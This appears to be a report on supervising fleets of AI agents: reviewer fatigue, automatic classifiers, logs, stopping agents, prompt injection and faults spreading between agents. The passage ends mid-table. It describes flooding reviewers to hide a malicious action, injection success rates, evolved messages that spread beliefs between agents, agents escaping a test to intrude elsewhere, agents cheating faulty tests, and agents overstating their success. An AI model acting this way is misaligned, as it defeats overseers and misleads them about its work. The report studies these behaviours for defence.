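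Careful review takes time even when nobody is in a hurry. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers each to approve or refuse 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

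Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, taking a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. A third group, who saw the same facts organised around the action's consequence, approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds, though the difference in unsafe approvals between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

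At those speeds, one reviewer could decide about 220 requests an hour from the short description, 93 from the log and 108 from the organised version. If 100 requests arrived an hour, each would wait an average of about half a minute for a decision with the short description and about seven minutes with the organised version. With the log, the reviewer would never catch up. A team that improves its approval screen by replacing the short description with the organised version may therefore need more reviewers.

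The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, a far higher share than real reviewers see. The experiment also didn't test the fuller screen on people who were rushing. It does show that people approve many unsafe actions even without a backlog.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

Programmers on GitHub submit code changes as pull requests, which someone on the project reviews before accepting them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests that AI agents had written over seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and divided the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done.

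Approval rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with every reviewer counted equally. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog, though reviewers may just have left the agents' work until last.

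Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload explains this best, but they didn't measure code quality, and developers updated all four main agents that year. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on, so the drop in comments fits either explanation. Yu and colleagues also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the calendar date. This is some evidence against the better-code explanation, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Even the most experienced group approved fewer than half of the changes they reviewed.

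Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Because the right answer was known, the study avoids the problem of code quality. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

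This study is the most direct evidence here that people catch less as prompts accumulate. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. If people who click quickly also see more prompts, part of the drop comes from differences between people rather than fatigue. Anthropic also used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

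### A simulation in which more review lets more danger through

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which Turan labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A program scores each action's risk, sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, and lets the rest go ahead.

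The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer catches 80% at the 35th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards. A low threshold wears out the reviewer, while a high one lets dangerous actions go ahead without review. The best setting lies between the two:

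| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve in this simulation is an assumption and didn't fit it to data from real people. It is unsurprising that a middle setting does best when the reviewer tires that quickly. The percentages also come from actions chosen to be difficult, and an ordinary working day would contain far fewer dangerous ones.

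Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that Turan's starting catch rate is also too high. Turan's reviewer starts by catching 100% of dangerous commands, but the testers refused only about 17% early in a session. If 17% is closer to the truth, keeping reviewers fresh would let them catch more than three times as many dangerous commands as tired reviewers do, but they would still miss about five in six.

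An attacker could also tire a reviewer on purpose. Turan hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, with C = 25. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the number of harmless actions reaches about 100.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who set permission rules in advance saw fewer prompts than people who had to review every action (10.9 on average, against 18.0), but blocked less overreach. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under those rules. The two groups' screens differed in other ways, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, an organisation that cuts the number of prompts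 should check whether people answer the remaining ones better.

### Less supervision, or a different kind?

People who use agents a lot often stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

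People may gradually stop supervising agents, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. As agents do more of the work, people get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The paper draws on decades of automation research and reports no new measurements.

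Anthropic prefers a second reading, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each step. New users have less need to interrupt because they can stop an action by refusing a prompt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. Another, at the software company Gusto, lets the agent work alone on most tasks but checks every call by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these success stories, but they show that some users do supervise agents this way.

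The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections in 32% and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February was a very heavy user and may have supervised differently from the start.

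Stepping in also works only if there is time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports that showed when they noticed it. At least some of the loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible. Many users therefore saw the damage promptly but too late to prevent it.

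Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script with hidden effects. Some involved both. Like other incident records, these reports can't show whether automatic approval is riskier per action, and people are more likely to report a deleted home directory than a prompt they refused.

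Salerno and colleagues found that how closely developers watch an agent depends on the risk of the task and their trust in the agent, but also on time and fatigue. Some developers therefore probably watch less closely because the task is low-risk or they trust the agent, and others because they are short of time or tired. The reason probably also varies for the same person at different times.

Better data could show which explanation dominates. Researchers could plant harmful actions in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stops before they cause damage. If experienced users now supervise by intervening, they should stop at least as many as new users do, and their interruptions should cluster around risky actions. If they have stopped supervising, they will stop fewer, and their interruptions will mostly concern speed and style. For the pull requests, researchers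 would need to know what share of approved changes later turned out to be faulty. A falling share would suggest that the extra trust was deserved, and a rising share would suggest that review had weakened.

### Using reviewers' time well

**Approval by risk tier** reserves human review for the actions that matter most. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions. A person would still decide on actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar, that reach outside the organisation, or that the system has low confidence in.

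In Anthropic's autonomy study, the company's own model, Claude, used the context of each call to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and it classified 0.8% as irreversible actions. At that rate, the refund fleet would take about 288 irreversible actions an hour. Five reviewers, each making 60 decisions an hour, could just keep up, and requests would wait an average of four and a half minutes before review. A sixth reviewer would cut the average wait to under half a minute.

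People also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe. A limit based on amount is clearer but easier to get around, since an agent could split a 90-euro refund into two of 45 euros to stay under a 50-euro limit. And as in the invoice example, a series of low-risk steps can add up to something the user prohibited.

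**Approval of plans** replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some rejections surely concern the approach rather than safety, but the rate suggests that people read plans. A supervisor could approve a plan to refund three hundred cracked kettles at 45 euros each, with a total limit of 13,500 euros. That takes one decision instead of three hundred, but a mistake could cost the full amount. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do. Software should therefore enforce the plan's limits and require the supervisor's approval before the agent exceeds them.

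Users can review an agent's changes to files after the work is done. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden damaging side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were held for the user to decide. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Holding changes to files can't reverse a sent email or a disclosed password, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

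A **workload cap** limits how many requests each reviewer receives in a given time. Reid and colleagues recommend setting it separately for each risk tier. If requests exceed the cap, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A short queue with falling review times is a warning that reviewers are keeping up by reading less.

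A cap protects the quality of review but doesn't remove the excess requests. If 58 arrive an hour and the cap is 40, the other 18 must be handled some other way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand keeps growing while capacity stays fixed, the share of requests that people can review falls toward zero. *SARC* recommends refusing requests by default when the queue overloads. For the shop, that means some customers wait longer for legitimate refunds. Approving requests automatically when their time runs out would remove the control when demand is highest, and an attacker could trigger these approvals by flooding the queue.

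**Planted test errors** show whether reviewers are still catching problems. The organisation adds requests that a reviewer should refuse and ensures that approving them has no effect. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have enough time. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

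Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. At one planted error an hour, that test takes 20 hours of reviewing, so an organization will get a usable figure for a team much sooner than for one person. Measuring the team may be better anyway, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may turn the results into performance scores.

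## Automatic checks, logs and stopping an agent in time

A reviewer who decides one request a minute can handle 480 in an eight-hour night, while the refund fleet makes 288,000 calls. Software therefore has to decide almost all of the calls. It usually applies fixed rules first, then passes any calls the rules don't settle to a classifier, which here is a language model that allows or blocks each action.

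### Fixed rules, then a classifier

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary software can test, such as "allow any look-up of an order" or "block any refund larger than the order". It gives the same answer every time, and no wording in a customer's message can change it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a gate that refused destructive operations. Without the gate, under neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With it, they requested a forbidden operation in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every request. In one case, the gate refused an agent seven times as the agent tried one credential after another.

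Many rules people care about are harder to express this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers had written in instruction files for Claude Code. An automatic count suggested that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labelling suggested a lower share. These controls can block a command, a folder or a web address, but they can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

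Claude Code's "auto mode" combines both methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that rules allow read-only tools and changes to files inside the project, while the classifier checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and launching subagents. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool outputs, so neither those explanations nor text on a hostile web page can persuade it to allow an action. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

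The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same material again before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Sample | Error | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

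### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates for both passes, the classifier blocks 83 of the harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Only about 2% of its blocks are therefore right. That share depends heavily on how common harmful actions are:

| Harmful actions in a million | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Misses | Share of blocks that are right |
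|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 17 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 170 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 1,700 | 68% |

The calculation combines rates from different samples. The 10,000 ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' everyday use, and the 52 overreaching ones came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Neither sample shows how often harmful actions occur, so 100 in a million is an assumption. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. This hardly affects the 2%, because even a classifier that missed nothing would be right in only 100 of 4,100 blocks, or 2.4%.

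Later tests found very different miss rates. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from its study of human testers, who had approved most of them. Its block rate stayed flat in long sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions.

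These results don't necessarily conflict, because a plainly dangerous planted command is much easier to judge than an ambiguous one. But they mean a company can't take any of these figures as the miss rate for its own agents. Anthropic's August article also gives no new rate for wrong blocks, the figure that would change the 2%.

A low share of correct blocks is tolerable if a wrong block causes little trouble. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and usually finds another way to do the job. But a person who spent a minute on each of the 4,083 blocks would need 68 hours to find the 83 correct ones. Using the quick pass alone would catch about ten more harmful actions in the million, but it would also add about 81,000 wrong blocks.

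Auto mode also asks for a person to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if it has no way to ask. Suppose the refund agents worked all night under the same limits and with the same rate of wrong blocks. At 720 calls an hour, each agent would reach 20 wrong blocks after an average of 5,000 calls, or just under seven hours. Wrong blocks alone would shut down most of the fleet before morning.

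### Checking effects as well as words

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep or discard them.

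With Caper, 6.7% of 682 programming tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% with five systems that judge only text and 19.7% with no check. The gap was wider on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool hid the damage, where 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 62.7% with auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

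Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command. Adding that delay to each of the refund agents' calls would reduce the work the fleet completes by about two fifths. The method also works much better for files than for payments, because an isolated copy can't show what a bank or a customer will do.

### What a log must record

When a check misses something, investigators depend on the log. Suppose a customer's address reaches a stranger, and the shop finds that a subagent sent the email. To learn why, the shop has to trace the subagent to the agent that started it, and that agent to the original ticket. Each log entry therefore needs:

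- the time, a number shared by the whole job, the agent's identity and the identity of the agent that started it
- the person the agent was acting for and the credential it used
- the tool, the exact details sent and the answer
- the material the agent had read, or a pointer to a stored copy
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the permission rules
- every decision by a rule, a classifier or a person, including refusals

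If the logs don't record which agent started each subagent, three hundred subagents leave three hundred separate histories. The shop also needs the version of each instruction to tell whether it has already replaced the faulty one.

No single system records all of this. In the gate experiment, the gate logged the seven refusals, but the log of the service behind it had no record of those requests because they never arrived. An agent's own report can't replace these logs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found that one of the four agents sometimes claimed more success than hidden tests confirmed. The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it.

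Even a complete log can look normal during an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and then approves payments through it. The log shows a trusted agent making payments it has permission to make, which delays detection.

### Why nobody can read it all

Reading one night's log from the refund fleet would take 400 hours at five seconds an entry. The raw data can be far larger than a list of calls. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the median record of what one command did inside the computer was 62.5 kilobytes. If every refund call produced that much, the fleet would write about 18 gigabytes a night.

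Organisations often keep only a sample of the calls their agents make. If three of a night's calls are harmful, a random 1% sample has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the shop would have to keep 63% of all calls. Sampling calls individually also separates calls that belong to the same job. If the shop keeps each call with a probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all seven calls for a given refund is about one in ten million. If it sampled 10% of whole jobs instead, it would keep all the calls for about one refund in ten.

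Summaries also lose rare events. A report that 99.99% of calls succeeded and the average refund was 45 euros would look the same whether or not one email contained the entire customer list. A language model asked to summarise the night's activity may well leave out that email because it is untypical.

A summary can be better if software uses preset rules for what it must include. Caper's report, which has a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, always covers lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network and the reading of protected files. It also shows how much was left out. But when Wu and colleagues removed the lines showing how each file had changed, the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

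The shop could keep records of every payment, deletion, outgoing email and refused call, and of a sample of the other jobs. It could also keep the full record for a few weeks, because nobody knows at the time which harmless-looking look-up will matter later. Full records contain customers' personal data, so keeping them longer increases the privacy risk.

### Noticing, deciding, revoking and undoing

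The response to a fault has four stages, illustrated below with invented times. Suppose a faulty update at midnight makes all of the fleet's refunds wrong, at about 86 a minute.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time | Wrong refunds meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | An alarm reacts to unusual totals | 20 minutes | 1,714 |
| Deciding | Someone with authority orders a stop | 15 minutes | 1,286 |
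| Revoking | The agents' last valid keys expire | 10 minutes | 857 |
| Undoing | Staff correct each refund, at five minutes each | 321 working hours | 0 |

The shop has paid out about 174,000 euros in 45 minutes, and one employee would need eight weeks to correct the refunds. A faster way to revoke keys would save at most ten of the 45 minutes. Better alarms and a night manager who is allowed to stop the fleet without asking anyone could save more.

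People can often order a stop before they know what caused the problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, which had broken out of a test.

Revoking a credential blocks new requests but doesn't cancel those already accepted. For example, refunds waiting in a payment company's queue will still go out. A database connection may stay open after an administrator changes the password. A system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept the token until it expires, even after it is revoked. A subagent with its own credential can also keep working after its parent agent has lost access.

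Perez lists six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Each stops the agent only partly. If the model stops answering, the program may still carry out instructions it already received. If an administrator cuts off one tool, the program may retry or use another. Shutting down the program's server doesn't prevent the program from restarting elsewhere. Different companies usually control these places, so the shop may not be able to reach all of them itself.

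To stop its fleet, the shop would have to prevent new agents from starting, revoke the credentials of agents and subagents, close open connections and cancel queued payments. It would then need to check with the payment company that refunds had stopped, because an agent log with no new entries could mean that logging had failed.

### What can be undone

Restoring an earlier copy works for data that hasn't left the organisation. It also removes legitimate changes made since the copy, so restoring a midnight copy of the database at 1 a.m. would erase an hour of real orders. Staff would have to find those orders in the logs and enter them again.

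Undoing a payment usually takes a second transaction to offset it, which engineers call compensation. The shop can ask a customer to return 45 euros, but the customer may have spent the money or may refuse. The shop also has to reopen the ticket and correct the confirmation email, and each step can fail or annoy someone. After a disclosure, the shop has fewer options. It can replace a leaked password and warn the people affected, but it can't make the recipient forget a leaked address.

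Letting agents undo their own damage has produced mixed results. YoloFS, the file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, did well in its creators' 11 tests. In Wu and colleagues' larger set of 102 harmful tasks, agents reversed changes in 66, and 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. On the 682 programming tasks, YoloFS did no better than no check at all. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that agents had already sent out.

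Perez proposes a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect when the potential harm justifies the wait. If the payment system held every refund for an hour, the shop could cancel all 3,857 wrong ones before any money left. Customers would wait an hour longer for refunds that often take days anyway. But the same delay would be unacceptable for an agent that shuts off a leaking gas valve.

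### Circuit breakers and trading halts

A circuit breaker acts without waiting for someone to notice a problem and decide what to do. It needs a quantity to measure, a limit, an action to take and a rule for starting again. The shop could pause its fleet whenever refunds exceed 170 a minute, about twice the normal rate. That would catch an agent stuck in a loop, but not the faulty update above, which made refunds wrong without making them more frequent. To catch that, the shop would need a second measure, such as the share of refunds without a photo of the damage. A batch of broken kettles could also trip the first limit, so someone must be able to restart the fleet quickly.

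Stock exchanges introduced such halts across whole markets after the crash of October 1987. In the United States, during most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index now pauses share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall pauses it again. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Trading stopped four times under these rules in March 2020. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, trading in a major futures contract stopped automatically for just five seconds, and prices steadied once it resumed.

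Badly chosen limits can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced automatic halts to stock trading when the market fell by 5% and 7%. They ended trading early on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt stopped them from selling. Agents won't panic like this, but an attacker who knows the limits can trigger a halt on purpose or stay just below the limit.

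Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. If the refund fleet stops between paying a customer and closing the ticket, another agent may later find the open ticket and pay again. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power can cause the chemical release that the operator wanted to prevent. Safety standards for machinery therefore distinguish an immediate loss of power from a controlled stop. Cutting power to a server can also destroy the logs that investigators need.

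In a controlled stop, each of the shop's agents would finish its current refund and take no new ticket. The shop would pay at most fifty more refunds, or 2,250 euros in total, and no job would be left half-finished. An immediate stop is better if an agent is deleting data or sending it out, because the next call could do most of the damage.

### Should the law require a way to stop agents?

Perez argues that no single company can stop a whole AI agent, because its parts belong to several companies, yet lawmakers write as if stopping one only required fitting a switch. Of the forty laws, standards and company policies Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam cover systems in operation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to "a halt in a safe state", but it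 doesn't define a safe state or specify when the system may restart. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so this requirement would not apply to it.

Perez would require every company that controls one of the six places to be able to stop an agent there, and to do so when ordered. The companies would agree on a plan before deployment. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud and model-hosting companies to halt a specified activity. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and be open to prompt review.

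The system would also have to verify who is giving an order instead of relying on the agent's judgment. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

To support the argument, Perez had two language models classify reported AI incidents. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Among autonomous systems that could have been stopped but had no means in place, 30 lacked a technical means and five lacked a legal one. But 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The database also contains few quick, successful stops, because people seldom report harm that didn't happen. The case for regulating software agents therefore rests more on how companies divide control than on the incident figures.

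Emergency powers can stop more than they are meant to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. Perez's proposed limits on orders are meant to prevent this, but they work only if companies can separate one customer's agents from another's.

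A duty to maintain and test a way to stop an agent is easier to justify than a new emergency power. A careful company would do much of this work anyway, and a customer has little leverage to make a large cloud provider take part. An emergency power relies on officials to judge, within minutes or hours, whether the danger from an agent outweighs the harm of halting it.

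## Attacks and errors that reach many agents at once

Stopping one faulty agent does little good if forty-nine others have the same fault. The shop's fifty refund agents run on the same model, follow the same instructions, call the same tools and read the same policy folder. Fifty human clerks would share a rulebook too, but one of them would probably ask about a misprint that allowed refunds for 3,000 days instead of 30, while all fifty agents might apply it.

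### One fault in a thousand copies

Suppose two companies each run 1,000 agents, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault on any night. The first company's agents fail independently, while the second's are identical copies, so either all of them fail or none do.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty agents per night | 1 | 1 |
| Nights with no faulty agent | 37% | 99.9% |
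| Chance of ten or more faulty agents in one night | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Likely worst night in ten years | 6 faulty agents | 1,000 faulty agents |

The company with separate faults gets regular practice at handling them. The other company has a 69% chance of going a whole year without any, but when faults do occur, it has to handle 1,000 at once.

Most fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. The second company could run half its agents on a different model. If the two models' faults are unrelated, the worst likely night would involve 500 agents instead of 1,000, but such nights would come about twice as often. An error in the instructions or the policy folder could still affect all 1,000 agents, because both halves share them.

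### Prompt injection at volume

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. For the shop, this material is the text of customers' complaints.

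If an attack succeeds in 0.1% of exposures, 10,000 exposures produce ten successes on average. Developers can measure the success rate by inviting people to attack their models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Every model failed at least once, and 3.2% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

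Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates also include participants' failed attempts while they searched for an attack that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack.

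This matters a great deal when many copies of the same agent are running. Suppose 410 of the 41,000 tickets the shop handles in a night contain injected text. At a success rate of 0.5%, about two of the injections work, and at 8.5%, about 35 do. If an attacker has already found wording that works half the time and puts it in all 410 tickets, about 205 work. The attacker can look for that wording in private, on any account with access to the same model.

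Running agents on several different models offers limited protection. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Using a mix of models should therefore prevent many crude attacks from working on every agent, but a good attack may still work on most of them.

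Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. With a sample that size, up to about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. In a more general test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 0.13% per attempt, close to the 0.1% in the example above.

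A model's attack success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without added safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a browser, the rate without added safeguards was about 31%.

Persistence helps attackers too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. When the researchers later tried up to ten attacks from a selected set for each forbidden behaviour, most models produced nearly all of those behaviours.

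In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications. It ranks hijacking of an agent's goals first. Four more of the risks can spread a fault from one agent to others: compromised components from suppliers, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and cascading failures. The other five are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list helps an organisation check that it hasn't overlooked a type of risk, but it doesn't estimate how often each type occurs.

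### When agents pass a fault on

A fault can also spread when agents read each other's work. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, to judge whether a disease will spread. The equivalent for agents is

R = agents that read an output × chance that each passes the fault on.

If five agents read each output and each has a 30% chance of passing on a fault in it, an affected agent spreads the fault to 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5). After ten steps, the fault has reached about 170 agents on average. Halving either the number of readers or the chance of passing on the fault lowers R to 0.75, and the fault reaches four agents on average, including the first. Even when R is 1.5, about a third of outbreaks die out on their own, and growth slows once most of the agents within reach have the fault.

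Shared files raise R by adding readers. If all fifty refund agents consult the same notes, a 3% chance of passing an error to each agent brings R to about 1.5. Errors can also spread quickly. If each step takes one minute, ten steps take half the 20 minutes that the shop's alarm needed to notice wrong refunds in the earlier example. The fault can also spread to the courier company if its agents read the shop's output. Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation's controls can reach every failure of this kind.

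In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether ideas can spread this way. They used a language model to evolve messages that would persuade an agent to adopt a belief or goal and pass it on. Some messages spread through chains of ten agents, even though each agent's working memory was empty when it met the next agent. The content often changed as it spread. In one chain, a claim about American dominance turned into advice about the type of computer the agents ran on, and it kept spreading. A company that searches its logs for the original wording could therefore miss later versions.

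Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and several leading models completely resisted a message about AI supremacy. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected the agent almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The messages in that study were designed to spread, but ordinary bad work can spread too, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, and wrote down the design and predictions of each before running it.

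Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent handed in correct code that failed the faulty test, or pointed out the mistake. A cheating agent got past that test, typically with code that gave the wrong answer on purpose.

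In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check usually labelled code accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. The results below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
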